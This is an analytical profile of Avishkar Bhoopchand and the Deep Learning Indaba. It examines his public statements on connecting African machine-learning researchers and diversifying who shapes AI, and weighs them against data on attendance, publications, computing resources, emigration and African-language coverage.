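# Avishkar Bhoopchand on building AI expertise in Africa and on who shapes AI

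## Who Avishkar Bhoopchand is and what he has said in public

Avishkar Bhoopchand is a South African research engineer at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, and a long-standing organiser of the Deep Learning Indaba, a volunteer-run charity that works to strengthen machine learning in Africa. Machine learning, the basis of current AI, is the building of computer systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Bhoopchand claims that talented people in Africa need connection with one another and practical support, and that AI must be built by a wider set of people than build it now if it is to serve everyone. It matters which words are his because his public record on these subjects is small. It consists of a few interviews, some short quotations in the press, a podcast and a commentary with six co-authors.

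### From Cape Town to DeepMind

Most of the public facts about Bhoopchand's career come from his own account in *Leading a movement to strengthen machine learning in Africa* (2022), an interview that his employer, DeepMind, published ahead of that year's Indaba. He studied at the University of Cape Town, where a lecturer on a course about intelligent agents showed the class a six-legged robot that had learned to walk from scratch. The robot had used reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries out actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Bhoopchand dates his interest in AI from that demonstration. But machine learning "wasn't really a viable career option in South Africa", he recalled, and like many of his fellow students he went into finance, where he worked as a software engineer for six years.

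Then deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, began to take off. Bhoopchand took online courses, including Andrew Ng's lectures, and won a scholarship to University College London for a master's degree in computational statistics and machine learning. He most wanted to work for DeepMind but doubted that he stood a chance, and he applied after his wife told him he had nothing to lose. His years in finance proved useful, because he could rely on his engineering skills in the daily work while he developed his research skills.

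His own career is the closest he has come to offering an example that supports his argument. He was interested in the field while in Cape Town, but there was no job for him there. He solved the problem with a scholarship abroad and a post in London, which would not do much to remedy it for South Africa. One career also cannot show how common the pattern was, though his remark about his fellow students suggests that he did not think himself unusual.

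He has mostly researched how artificial agents learn and how to compare them. The bibliography entry *Avishkar Bhoopchand* lists at least ten papers from 2016 to 2024. Their subjects include code suggestions for Python programmers, agents that adapt quickly to new tasks, the use of social choice theory (the mathematics of voting) to evaluate agents, and generative AI in education. In 2022 he was working in DeepMind's game theory and multi-agent team, and said he was proudest of a project that had trained agents in a simulated three-dimensional world to watch an expert perform a new task, copy it and remember it. Researchers call this ability cultural transmission.

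He told DeepMind that such work might one day help to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. He also hoped that general AI systems would help doctors understand and treat depression. So he complains about who builds AI as someone who works in the field and wants it to succeed.

His exact current title is less certain. Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Postdoc Georgina Curto Chairs IJCAI AI for Good Symposium*, an account of a meeting in Johannesburg in December 2023, lists him among the speakers as a senior research engineer. The latest evidence is Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2026* (2026), a programme of the company's activities at the Indaba in Lagos that August. It names him first among the presenters of a tutorial but gives no job titles. Several people on the programme work mainly for other organisations, so his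 inclusion does not prove that Google employs him. Together with the earlier record, though, the programme makes it very likely that he is still at Google DeepMind.

### The organisation he helps to run

"Indaba" is a Zulu and Xhosa word for a gathering to discuss matters of importance to a community. The Deep Learning Indaba holds one each year, though it skipped 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. For a week, students, researchers and people from industry attend lectures and programming sessions and present their own work. Local organisers also run smaller meetings, called IndabaX, in individual countries. Mohamed, Paquet and Moorosi (2019) wrote in *Together We Build African Artificial Intelligence*, their report on the second Indaba, that the annual meeting was meant to build a community, IndabaX to create leaders in each country, and a set of awards to recognise excellent research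 and innovation by Africans.

The organisation began in 2017 with a first meeting at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Its best-known founder is Shakir Mohamed, a DeepMind researcher who grew up in South Africa. According to TIME's *Shakir Mohamed*, he noticed early in his career how few researchers came from Africa. Deep Learning Indaba's *Organising Committee* lists eight members of the first committee: Mohamed, Ulrich Paquet, Vukosi Marivate, Benjamin Rosman, Nyalleng Moorosi, Stephan Gouws, Willie Brink and Richard Klein. Three of them worked for DeepMind or Google in London, and most of the others held posts at South African universities or South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research. The Indaba has therefore had close ties to Bhoopchand's employer from the start, and Google and Google DeepMind were still among its sponsors in 2026.

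Bhoopchand is not on that first list, although in 2022 he told the founding story in the first person plural, saying that "we" had expected about 30 students and more than 700 people applied. He may have helped in 2017 in some smaller way, but it is safer to read the "we" as a member speaking for his organisation. The earliest firm record of him is in Mohamed and colleagues' report on the 2018 meeting, which lists him among thirteen organisers, as a research engineer at DeepMind. They headed the list "Indaba Abantu", the Deep Learning Indaba's name for its steering group, so he has probably been part of the leadership since that year.

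By 2022 he was describing himself as a member of the steering committee, and he had started the Indaba's mentorship programme during the pandemic to keep the community engaged. The Deep Learning Indaba then made him one of three general chairs for its 2023 meeting in Accra, Ghana, together with Amal Rannen-Triki, a colleague at Google DeepMind, and Delali Agbenyegah, a data scientist at the software company Shopify. Agbenyegah and the economist Augustine Denteh, who led the local organisers, explained in the Business & Financial Times (2023) that the general chairs led the steering committee. (They also spelled his name "Boobchand", which anyone searching for him may want to know.)

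He has stayed involved since, in less prominent roles. In 2025 he chaired the Deep Learning Indaba's team for Baobab, the software it uses to handle applications, and advised the mentorship programme. The Deep Learning Indaba's *2026 Organisers* lists him as an adviser to the communication team, and Google Research also placed him on the operations committee that year.

Bhoopchand is a long-serving senior volunteer at the Indaba, but he has not been one of the people legally responsible for the charity. Mohamed and colleagues called in 2019 for a formal legal body as a matter of urgency, and the Indaba is now a non-profit company registered in England and Wales, with a board of trustees. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Trustees DEEP LEARNING INDABA LIMITED*, dates the first appointments to September 2023 and lists Mohamed as chair. Bhoopchand does not appear there or among the five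 trustees on the Indaba's own list for 2026. His long service gives weight to what he reports about how the Indaba works, but not every remark he makes is the organisation's position.

The Indaba's stated aim goes beyond training. Deep Learning Indaba's *Yɛbɛtumi (“We Can”)*, which announced the Accra meeting, said the organisers wanted Africans to be "active shapers and owners" of advances in AI and not only observers and receivers. The University of Pretoria's *Go Tsamaya Ke Go Bona* (2019) had already described the vision as one of Africans becoming critical contributors, owners and shapers, and the Indaba still uses the later wording in its *Strengthening AI in Africa*.

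Shaping AI and owning it require different things. A Kenyan engineer at a Californian company may shape a system that no African owns, and an African firm may own a product whose main parts other people designed elsewhere. Training and contacts can help people shape AI, but ownership also takes money, computing power and institutions. The mission statement leaves open how shaping AI is to lead to owning it. The phrase is the organisation's, and Bhoopchand has worked under it for years, but he has not used the word "owners" in his own quoted remarks. The closest he has come is saying that Africans should deal with the West "as equals".

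### The public record, item by item

Much of the evidence about Bhoopchand's views comes from documents he co-wrote or did not write at all. An Indaba report shows what the organisation says about itself, even for a year in which he was a general chair. A joint paper or commentary shows what he agreed to put his name to, but not who had the idea or chose the words. Only his own answers and direct quotations justify writing "Bhoopchand thinks".

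By that standard, the 2022 DeepMind interview is worth more than everything else combined. He answers at length and in the first person, and already makes both halves of his argument. He said African researchers had been working in silos, some of them unaware that colleagues down the road were studying the same subject. He also said that to make AI for everyone, "we must have representation from a diverse set of voices". DeepMind chose the questions for a series about life at the company, and nobody pressed him on a figure or asked what would count against his view. He was speaking as an organiser of the Indaba to an employer with its own reasons to be pleased, so his statements about its success are better evidence of what he believes than that he is right.

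In November 2022 Yassine Yaakoubi, a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, and Chris Emezue, a research student at the Mila institute in Quebec, wrote about that year's Indaba for OR/MS Today, a magazine of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. Their article, *Deep Learning Indaba* (2022), quotes one sentence from Bhoopchand, who told them "Networking is what Indaba is all about" and went on to speak of building the community and starting new projects. They wrote the rest themselves, including a passage on the need for a diverse set of voices that sounds very much like him.

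Yaakoubi and Emezue also describe the 30 expected students, the 700 applications, the "annual celebration of African AI" and the meetings in nearly 30 countries in almost the same words Bhoopchand had used in his DeepMind interview some months earlier. They may have borrowed from the interview, or both texts may draw on the Indaba's own publicity. Either way, the article is not independent evidence for those facts.

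He spoke in Johannesburg on 5 or 6 December 2023, at a symposium on AI for social good chaired by Georgina Curto, then a postdoctoral fellow at the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab. The lab's account of the two days covers topics such as how to consult local communities about the goals of AI projects and how to provide accredited computer science teaching to a young and growing population, but it does not attribute any of them to him.

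His most quoted remark dates from the following month. *Africa's deep think in being an AI leader* (2024), an editorial published on 8 January in the American newspaper The Christian Science Monitor, quoted two sentences from an interview he had given to Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities. He asks for a relationship with the West "as equals" and rejects one based on charity, testing foreign technology or extracting resources. The sentences are quoted under his name, so they count as his, but they are a second-hand excerpt without the question that prompted them. The editorial's other views, such as its comparison of African start-ups with the early days of Silicon Valley, are the newspaper's and not Bhoopchand's.

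A second article makes the attribution slightly less certain. Technology Times' *Johannesburg*, a short unsigned piece about an AI conference at the University of Johannesburg, seems to paraphrase the same Inside Higher Ed report without naming it. Its writer credits Bhoopchand with a remark about a boom in "grassroots AI" on the continent, but attributes the warning about testing grounds to Vukosi Marivate, the University of Pretoria professor who helped found the Indaba. Both men may well have said something similar, since they have worked together for years. If only one of them did, the direct quotation in The Christian Science Monitor deserves more trust than a paraphrase with no stated source. The "grassroots" remark is supported only by the paraphrase, so it is best treated as probable.

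The podcast is the least informative source, though it looks the most promising. It establishes a date and a subject but supplies no statement of his views. The African technology outlet iAfrikan recorded the 26-minute conversation with him in Accra during the 2023 Indaba and released it on 15 July 2024. According to the show notes for iAfrikan's *Leadership And Collaboration In AI* (2024), the episode covers his career and how the general chairs worked with the local organising committee. In the notes, the producers praise his path from finance to DeepMind, which they say "perfectly embodies" what today's AI calls for. The Deep Learning Indaba names iAfrikan as its media partner, so the episode, like the DeepMind interview, comes from an organisation with a stake in the story.

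In May 2025 the magazine Nature Africa published a commentary, *Africa leading the global effort for AI that works for all*. Bhoopchand is the fourth of its seven authors, after Curto, Frank Dignum and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse and before Sibusisiwe Makhanya, Marivate and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem. All of his co-authors except Dignum had chaired the Johannesburg symposium or spoken on its panels, and the organisers had announced that recommendations would follow. The commentary very probably grew out of that meeting.

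Curto seems to have led the work on the article. She later presented it in an interview with her new employer, United Nations University, titled *Africa Leading the Global Effort for AI that Works for All*, whose introduction calls it "her Nature Africa article". It is the most developed argument that carries Bhoopchand's name, but also the one in which his own contribution is hardest to identify. He endorsed it, but the claims that go beyond what he has said in interviews belong to the seven authors jointly.

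The latest item is *Predicting the Next Token in Africa*, a tutorial he gave in Lagos on 3 August 2026. Its subtitle describes a path from training large language models to responsible innovation on the continent. He presented it with six others, all on the team of AIMS's *AI Research Foundations for Higher Education*, a programme that prepares lecturers at 30 African universities to teach a Google DeepMind curriculum. The title fits both of his interests, but it is weak evidence of what he himself said, since he was one of seven presenters.

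## How meetings and mentoring are meant to build expertise in Africa

Bhoopchand made his case for meetings and mentoring in a 2022 interview with DeepMind. Africa already has talented and interested people, he says, but they work in isolation, sometimes unaware of one another. Meetings and mentoring bring them together, and they go on to write papers together, get jobs at large technology companies, and set up start-ups and grassroots AI projects.

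On this account, the main obstacle is isolation, which a week-long meeting run by volunteers can help reduce. But if African researchers mostly lack computers, salaries or teachers, introducing them to one another will help much less.

### What the 2017 applications showed

As evidence of talent and interest, Bhoopchand cites the 700 applications that came in when 30 students were expected. In his view, this "clearly showed the need for connection".

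The number of applications is sound. In *Strengthening African Machine Learning*, his report on that first meeting, Mohamed (2017) counted almost 750 applications and almost 300 participants. The expected number is less certain. *An Indaba to Advance Data Talent*, a data.org profile of the co-founder Vukosi Marivate, says the organisers expected about 50 people and more than 300 came. Mohamed gave no starting figure, but he wrote that the organisers had first planned a small series of lectures, and they ended up with a budget for 350 people. Thirty and fifty are both plausible memories of an early plan. The choice of comparison affects the ratio more. Bhoopchand compares expected students with applications, which gives more than twenty to one, while the profile compares expected people with those who came, which gives about six to one.

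Either way, far more people wanted to come than the organisers had foreseen. Their reasons are less clear. Students paid no registration fee, and the programme offered lectures by leading researchers, programming sessions and employers' recruitment stands. According to Mohamed, participants hoped to build their confidence and ability, plan their careers and see what machine learning could do for their communities. He does not mention meeting other researchers, although several participants praised it afterwards. So although the applications are good evidence of interest, they only weakly support the idea that people needed connection.

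The application numbers are also weak evidence of talent, since applicants rated their own skills in calculus, linear algebra and programming. Marivate told data.org that the talent was already there and that the Indaba had not discovered it. He is still probably right, because it would be strange if so much interest came with no ability.

### Why researchers work apart

Researchers' accounts of their own working lives are better evidence of isolation. Mohamed reported that silos came up repeatedly, both while the organisers planned the 2017 meeting and during it. Many students did not know where to look for a supervisor, and one participant wrote that in their department "knowledgeable faculty just don't exist". Nearly ten years later, the Deep Learning Indaba (2026) published a testimonial from an engineer who recalled learning about AI "mostly in the corners" before attending. The organisers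 chose these quotations, and people who feel isolated are more likely to apply to such a meeting, but the complaint is specific and has persisted.

Mohamed also gave a cause that Bhoopchand leaves out. South African universities received money for publications, and the funding system split the money for each paper equally among the authors' institutions. If a paper is worth 100 units, two universities that each publish one alone get 100 each, but a joint paper earns each of them 50. To break even, they would have to produce two joint papers in the time that each had needed for one of its own. South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research went further and divided the credit by the number of authors when it considered promotions.

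Under rules like these, two researchers who work near each other might know each other well and still have a reason not to collaborate. Meetings can introduce researchers to each other but don't change that incentive, which is why Mohamed asked for an urgent change of policy. His examples are South African and date from 2017, so they can't explain isolation across the whole continent today, but they do show that being "unaware of each other" is only part of the problem.

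### What each programme adds

The annual week combines a summer school with a research conference and moves from country to country. The workshops may be its most productive part. In Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report* (2025), the trustees trace several lasting research groups to these workshops, including SisonkeBiotik (health), Ro'ya (computer vision), AfriClimate AI (climate) and Masakhane (African languages). This is the best support for Bhoopchand's claim that connection leads to new grassroots projects, because a group that began in a workshop owes something to it.

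IndabaX takes the model to people who can't travel to the main meeting and gives local organisers practice in leading. The central organisation gives each event about $2,000, and universities, companies and local sponsors supply the rest.

Grants fund work after the meetings end. The Deep Learning Indaba reported that in 2024 it had distributed about $500,000 from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, to a handful of projects on African languages. It also runs the Ideathon, a competition in which teams develop a proposal with a mentor and the winners receive small sums or computing credits. One early Ideathon team became Amathambo AI, a start-up whose software draws up rosters for hospital doctors. By the end of 2024, doctors in South African public hospitals were trying it.

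The mentorship programme, which Bhoopchand started during the pandemic, supports people between meetings. The Deep Learning Indaba describes it as short-term, personal help from a matched mentor with a particular task, such as turning an idea into an experiment, writing a paper, preparing a CV or applying for a degree. This suits someone who is nearly ready and needs an experienced reader, but it is a poor substitute for a doctoral supervisor, who works with a student for years. Mohamed had identified the lack of supervisors as a self-perpetuating problem, because it limits how many students earn doctorates and can later become supervisors themselves.

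### Papers at NeurIPS

Bhoopchand said that in 2017 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had no papers with an African author based at an African institution. He said the Indaba's alumni have since published there and at all the other major conferences.

Bhoopchand's figure of zero is correct, but the year he gives is wrong, or at least unsupported. Mohamed counted the accepted papers for 2016 and found none with an author at an African research institution. He also found none in the previous ten years. He published his count in November 2017, before that year's conference, so it can't cover 2017. Bhoopchand seems to have moved the finding to the year of the first Indaba because it makes a neater starting point there.

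Mohamed acknowledged that his count covered only accepted papers, not submissions, and left out other conferences and Africans working abroad. He also compared Africa with India and China. Indian institutions had no accepted papers in 2006 either, but a decade later they had about 20 authors a year, and China had risen faster still. India's rise shows that a country can start from zero, but India and China both rose without a Deep Learning Indaba, so an increase in African papers after 2017 would not by itself show that the Indaba had caused it.

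Nobody seems to have repeated Mohamed's count for a recent year, though it would take only a few days. Only partial evidence is available. *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), by InstaDeep, a company that began in Tunis, reports three accepted papers. One was chosen for a talk, which the company described as bringing African expertise to centre stage. However, InstaDeep has offices on several continents, so one can't simply add its papers to an African total. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper accepted that year and found that leading research increasingly comes from Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco.

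NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions and accepted 24.52% of them, or about 5,290 papers, according to the Japanese research centre RIKEN AIP (2025). African institutions would need 53 papers to reach 1%. Bhoopchand's statement that alumni now publish at NeurIPS could therefore be true even if the African share remained tiny.

African researchers are writing more papers for African venues. The Indaba accepted 19 of about 95 submissions for its first full volume of proceedings in 2025. Folorunso, Ogundokun and Oladipo (2026) reported in *Preface* that IndabaX Nigeria alone received 176 submissions, nearly twice as many as the continental meeting had the year before, and accepted 32. Reviewers assessed the papers and the volumes are public, but acceptance at these meetings is a different test from acceptance at NeurIPS.

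### How much has grown, and how far mentoring reaches

The Indaba is much bigger than it was in 2017, as the organisers' counts and the OR/MS Today article on the 2022 meeting show.

| Year | Applications | People attending in person | IndabaX | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | almost 750 | almost 300 | not yet begun | Mohamed |
| 2022 | no figure | 400 | nearly 30 countries | OR/MS Today |
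| 2024 | 2,775 | 617 | 47 countries chosen, 44 events reported | Deep Learning Indaba |
| 2025 | 2,974 | 988 | 47 countries chosen, 44 events held | Deep Learning Indaba |

Attendance has grown less steadily than the first and last rows suggest. It roughly doubled in 2018, according to data.org, fell to 400 at the first meeting after the pandemic, and was only back to about 600 in 2024. In 2025 it rose by 60% to 988, while applications rose by just 7% and the number of travel grants went from 200 to 390. The record attendance therefore mainly reflects more room and more money to meet demand that already existed.

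About 6,000 people attended IndabaX events in 2025, or roughly 136 per event. In *The Deep Learning Indaba is, and always will be, its people*, Marivate (2026) again put the number of countries in the IndabaX network at 47 out of 55 for 2026. The organisers do not appear to have published an attendance figure for the Lagos meeting.

Mentoring reaches far fewer people than the meetings. The Deep Learning Indaba counted 135 pairs of mentors and mentees in 2025. If every pair had involved a different person from the Kigali meeting, that would be 14% of those attending, or just under 2% of attendance at the main meeting and the IndabaX events combined. Twenty of the pairs helped authors with manuscripts, 54 helped Ideathon teams, and the other 61 were for people who had asked for advice on their own work or career. Each team has several members, so the number of people helped is somewhat higher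 than the number of pairs. There was also lighter contact during the week, including breakfasts with senior researchers for which 130 people signed up each day.

The programme also loses some people after they sign up. Between 2020 and 2024 it had 955 sign-ups and 649 completed sessions, about two sessions for every three sign-ups. That is respectable for a volunteer scheme. But most people who attend an Indaba event never get one-to-one mentoring, even if mentoring is what turns a week's enthusiasm into a paper or a career.

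### What an evaluation would need

All these figures measure activity, not what the same people would have done without the Indaba. There is good reason to think many would have done well anyway, since they were interested enough to apply and a panel then picked the more promising applicants. Participants surveyed in 2025 gave the Indaba 4.5 out of 5 for helping to shape their ideas about study and careers. That rating shows gratitude and perhaps influence, but it doesn't measure how much difference the Indaba made.

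In its report for 2024, the Deep Learning Indaba wrote that it knew of effects on studies and employment only "anecdotally". A year later, the trustees acknowledged that nobody had yet "systematically evidenced" the long-term outcomes they value most, and announced that they would survey alumni at the meeting and again six and twelve months later.

Those surveys will help, but they have no comparison group, and a year is short when a doctorate takes three or more. A convincing evaluation would follow both successful and unsuccessful applicants and record where they worked several years later, what they had published and with whom. Comparing the two groups directly would overstate the Indaba's effect, because the panel chose the stronger applicants. In 2017, however, the panel sorted applications into clear acceptances, clear rejections and a borderline group. If places within such a borderline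 group were assigned by lottery, those who got a place and those who didn't would differ only by chance.

The organisers may already have done something similar by accident. The Deep Learning Indaba (2026) offered paid tickets to the Lagos meeting by lottery. If the draw was random and someone kept the list of those who lost, comparing them with the winners would be a fair test at very little cost, at least for people who could afford a ticket. It would probably understate the effect of attending, since the losers could still use the free teaching materials online or go to an IndabaX.

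### What connection cannot supply

Even if the meetings work as Bhoopchand hopes, researchers who meet there and decide to train a model together will need computing power. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Agbeyangi and Lukose (2026) in *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*. Specialised processors for training models are scarce outside a few hubs, and power cuts happen daily in much of West and Central Africa. Researchers can rent computers abroad, but they pay more and their data takes longer to travel. A gigabyte of mobile data costs about 5% of average monthly income per person, while the United Nations target is 2% or less.

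They also need someone to pay them. Marivate told data.org that African governments and industries were not investing enough in basic research, and said, "We need African organizations to come to the party." A $2,000 grant can fund a conference for a day or two, but it can't support a laboratory.

University teaching is a further difficulty. For *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025), Aryee, Davies and colleagues surveyed 156 people at universities and in industry in Ghana, Rwanda, Namibia, Kenya and Zambia. Respondents largely agreed that AI would shape their fields. But students averaged only 1.43 on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always) for engagement in AI coursework or research, and 0.98 for taking part in AI activities, which is about "occasionally". Even among those who thought their AI courses very relevant to industry, 28% agreed that they were ready for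 the job market, 22% disagreed and 41% were neutral. The abstract describes most of this group as feeling well prepared, which these figures don't support. Well over half of the respondents were in Ghana, and the researchers recruited through university networks, so the results can't be reliably generalized to Africa as a whole. They are, however, consistent with what Mohamed's participants said about their departments eight years earlier.

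This suggests that how much connection helps people depends on where they work. Someone at a well-equipped university in Johannesburg may need only a collaborator, while someone at a small rural university may come home inspired but lack the resources to do the work. None of this refutes Bhoopchand, who never said connection was enough, and the Indaba has tried to find money and computing credits for its members.

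### Graduates who leave

Bhoopchand counts members who have "gotten jobs at top tech companies" among the Indaba's successes. He specifies that the start-ups he mentions are on the continent, but does not say where the jobs are. If many members took jobs in London or California, as Bhoopchand did, their success is also a loss for the African universities that might have employed them. The mentorship programme offers help with applications to universities in the United States and elsewhere, and Google DeepMind held about 20 mock job interviews at the 2024 meeting.

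Mohamed, one of the organisers, worried in 2017 that having so many speakers and sponsors from foreign technology companies would give the impression that people had to leave Africa to do important work. He proposed a careers fair with African banks, mining firms, universities and start-ups. He also hoped that a critical mass of trained people would ease the problem, which is reasonable only if enough of them stay.

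The best reply to the objection is that ambitious graduates, including Bhoopchand and Mohamed, were already leaving before the Indaba existed. They left as individuals, whereas the Indaba gives those who go a way to keep contributing. It exists largely because emigrants in London wanted to build something at home. Some emigrants also return. Marivate went back to South Africa after taking his doctorate at Rutgers University in the United States. A job at a large technology company need not be abroad either. Marivate pointed out to data.org that Google and Microsoft had been expanding in Africa, and he thought a visible pool of talent was part of the attraction.

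This is a good reply, but it works better for the community than for the universities. An emigrant can mentor a few people a year from London, while a lecturer who stays may teach hundreds of students and supervise the next lecturers. The net effect of emigration depends on how many people leave, how many return and how many would have left anyway. There seem to be no published figures on any of these for the Indaba's alumni, though the planned surveys could provide the first two if they included a question about where people live.

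### Training the lecturers instead

One alternative is to start with the people who teach. The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences does this at 30 universities through AI Research Foundations for Higher Education. The programme's team gave the Lagos tutorial with Bhoopchand, but no public record shows that the programme was his idea.

Its attraction is the number of students it could reach. If one lecturer at each of the 30 universities taught the course to 50 students a year (an invented but modest number), 1,500 students would take it annually, 1.5 times as many as attended the Indaba in 2025. It would also reach students who would never have heard of the Indaba or thought of applying, and teach them inside the institutions whose weakness Aryee and colleagues describe.

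Training lecturers to teach a curriculum does not connect students in Kigali with students in Dakar, and if a trained lecturer takes a job abroad, the university may lose the whole course. Students also still need computers to practise on. The programme relies on a curriculum from Google DeepMind, a foreign company, which is slightly at odds with the ambition that Africans should shape the field, though lecturers can adapt what they teach.

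The two approaches would probably work better together. Few lecturers attended the first Indaba, and one academic there warned that it would be hard to find the money to come again. By 2025 the organisers counted 120 early-career researchers and academics among those attending. A lecturer who comes to the Indaba can take home contacts as well as course material, and is more likely than most participants to have students to share them with.

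## Why he wants a wider set of people to shape AI

Bhoopchand wants a wider set of people to shape AI, as well as more African researchers. Having more researchers would not necessarily change who shapes AI, since many of them might spend their careers carrying out other people's plans. He told DeepMind that diversity, equity and inclusion in the workplace lead to better outcomes, and that AI for all requires "representation from a diverse set of voices". He also told Inside Higher Ed that Africans should deal with the West as equals.

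Each of these three claims could be true without the others, so evidence for one does little to support the other two. A company might recruit a very diverse staff and do better work as a result, yet build products only for rich countries. Another might build products that serve Africans well while executives in California make every decision about them.

### Diversity and the performance of teams

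Bhoopchand has done a good deal of work at DeepMind on diversity, equity and inclusion, which covers efforts to recruit, treat fairly and involve people from underrepresented or disadvantaged groups. In 2022 he was helping to run an internal workshop on allyship, which he described as using one's privilege and power to challenge the status quo in support of marginalised people. He belonged to working groups on diversity in hiring and on the inclusion of research engineers. He also mentored students in the company's scholarship programme, which has partnerships in Africa and elsewhere. He did not report results for this work.

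He called himself "a strong believer" in better outcomes but did not say which outcomes he meant. If he meant team performance, the evidence supports him only slightly. In a meta-analysis, Wallrich and colleagues (2024) statistically combined more than 600 reports on team diversity and performance. Demographic diversity, differences in people's jobs and training, and differences in how people think were each associated with better performance on average, but the correlations were below 0.1.

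A correlation of 0.1 would mean that diversity accounts for 1% of the variation in performance. If two teams were picked at random, the more diverse one would perform better about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if diversity and performance were unrelated.

The link was somewhat stronger for complex tasks and creative work, which describes AI research fairly well, so Bhoopchand's belief may hold better at DeepMind than at a typical company. But Wallrich and colleagues studied who was in the teams, so their findings are weak evidence on whether allyship workshops work. The correlation also doesn't show whether diversity improved the teams or good teams attracted a wider range of people. The reasons for fair hiring that don't depend on performance look stronger than the one he gave.

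### From who is present to whom a system serves

The claim about AI for all would hold even if diverse teams performed no better, because it concerns the people a system serves. Bhoopchand made it in half a sentence without explaining his reasoning, which is probably something like this. People tend to work on problems they know about, and their choice of problem affects which data they collect and which tests they run. Developers then fix the failures they find in testing, so the finished system works best for the people whose needs they tested.

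The step about tests is the least obvious. Suppose that 1% of the questions in a test are in Wolof, a language spoken in Senegal, and a system gets them all wrong. Its overall score drops by one percentage point, so a developer who looks only at that score will probably miss the problem.

One of the winning teams in the Indaba's 2025 Ideathon is working on a failure of this kind in models that identify animals in wildlife camera pictures. According to the Deep Learning Indaba, these models have high overall accuracy but keep missing leopards, pangolins and other rare species, which matter most for conservation. The team's model prioritises threatened species and sends doubtful pictures to an expert.

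Other prizewinners that year show how local knowledge can affect the choice of problem and data. A team called AuthMed is building a phone app that checks medicine packaging for signs of counterfeiting. Cynthia Amol, a Kenyan student, won the award for master's research with a dataset for detecting political misinformation in text that mixes Swahili and English. A team in London would have been less likely to think of either project. Judges picked these projects because they were unusually good, so they don't show how often local knowledge has this effect.

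The argument that a wider set of people will work on different problems is weaker than it looks. *Our Impact*, published by AfriDSAI, a University of Pretoria institute led by Vukosi Marivate, quotes Bhoopchand as saying that, in his experience, people who push for innovation to reach their communities "tend to be very different" from those who chase scientific prestige. An African researcher at a leading laboratory may well choose the same prestigious problems as everyone else there. Bhoopchand's own main subjects, learning agents and ways to compare them, have no particular link to Africa. Hiring a wider set of people will change a laboratory's agenda only if some of them want to work on something different and their managers let them.

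Moletsane (2026), in *AI inclusivity and the centrality of Africa*, comes closest to a scholarly version of Bhoopchand's claim. Moletsane reviewed literature from 2018 to 2025 and concluded that inclusive AI is unattainable unless Africans take part in producing data, developing models and governing the technology. But the review is qualitative, and its framework assumes that data, participation and outcomes are linked, so it can't show how strong each link is.

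### Masakhane and African languages

Masakhane, the research community for African languages that grew out of an Indaba workshop, is a real example of these steps. Its early work included machine translation, where most research had concentrated on a few languages with a lot of text online. In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), Nekoto and colleagues described a different approach, in which speakers and translators worked alongside researchers, and people with no formal training in the field could contribute.

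Because the participants chose to work on their own languages, the data included text that a company gathering it from the web would mostly have missed. Some Nigerians translated their own writing into Yoruba and Igbo, and a Namibian participant worked with Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers.

It also affected the tests. The group produced benchmarks, or standard tests, for more than 30 languages, and people judged translation quality for about a third of them. Human judges matter because an automatic score measures how closely a translation matches a reference text, and a translation that leaves out the word "not" may match almost perfectly while reversing the meaning.

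It is harder to say whether all this changed whom translation systems serve. The researchers released their data and models, but a clinic or a school can't do much with a model until someone turns it into a product. Lelapa AI has done this for some African languages with Vulavula, a commercial platform. *2026, the year we shine* (Marivate, 2025) describes Marivate as a co-founder of both Masakhane and Lelapa, so at least one person has been involved in both the research and the product.

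Coverage was still poor five years later. Hussen and colleagues (2025), whose study the Deep Learning Indaba highlights, examined 20 language models and found that they supported only 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. Four languages dominated across all the models. The share of Africans left out was smaller than the share of languages, because some of the supported languages have tens of millions of speakers. But support does not guarantee quality. Moorosi (2024), in *Better data sets won't solve the problem*, wrote that large companies' language models consistently underperformed in African languages. Developers have released much stronger models since, so both findings may overstate the present gap.

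The history also makes Bhoopchand's word "must" harder to defend. In 2022 Meta released a translation system that covered 55 African languages, more than Masakhane's first benchmarks did. A rich foreign company can evidently do much of this work if it decides to. But Meta interviewed speakers of neglected languages and paid professional translators, which suggests that speakers have to be involved, though not necessarily as permanent staff. If this kind of involvement counts as representation, Bhoopchand is right, but he is asking for less than he seems to be.

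Some of his colleagues at the Indaba would ask for more. Moorosi, one of its founders, argued that AI for Africa must be developed in Africa. In *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape*, Nigatu (2026) reflects on a workshop at the Lagos meeting and calls the mere inclusion of African languages in a large data collection "borderline theatrical". Nigatu argues that meaningful inclusion also has to be social, political and economic.

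Nigatu reports a finding that supports Bhoopchand's view better than his own remarks do. The African AI Atlas, which Chris Emezue presented in Lagos, searched for African data beyond the repositories AI researchers normally use. It found 7.5 times more data than had been counted under stricter definitions. The people doing the search changed what counted as data. African researchers also build on one another's tests. In *deep learning indaba 2026 reflection*, an attendee developing a test of mathematical reasoning in South African languages describes meeting David Ifeoluwa Adelani. Adelani's work on the benchmarks IrokoBench and AfriMGSM features throughout the attendee's literature review.

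### Dealing with the West as equals

"We need to show up in our relationship with the West as equals," Bhoopchand said in the interview that The Christian Science Monitor quoted. He does not want Africa to be a charity case, a testing ground or a source of resources.

In each of these, the African side has little say over the terms. A donor decides what help to give. People on a testing ground bear the risks of a system that others will profit from, and a company that extracts data may return very little. Equality therefore seems to require bargaining power, including the power to refuse, which is much more than having Africans on a development team.

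The worry about testing grounds has support within the Indaba. Writing as chair of its awards programme, Birhane (2024) said in *The future of AI in Africa, built by Africans, that benefits Africans* that African communities tend to pay "the highest price" for AI's failures and that the promised benefits might never come. Bhoopchand is more hopeful about the technology but shares the concern about who bears the risk.

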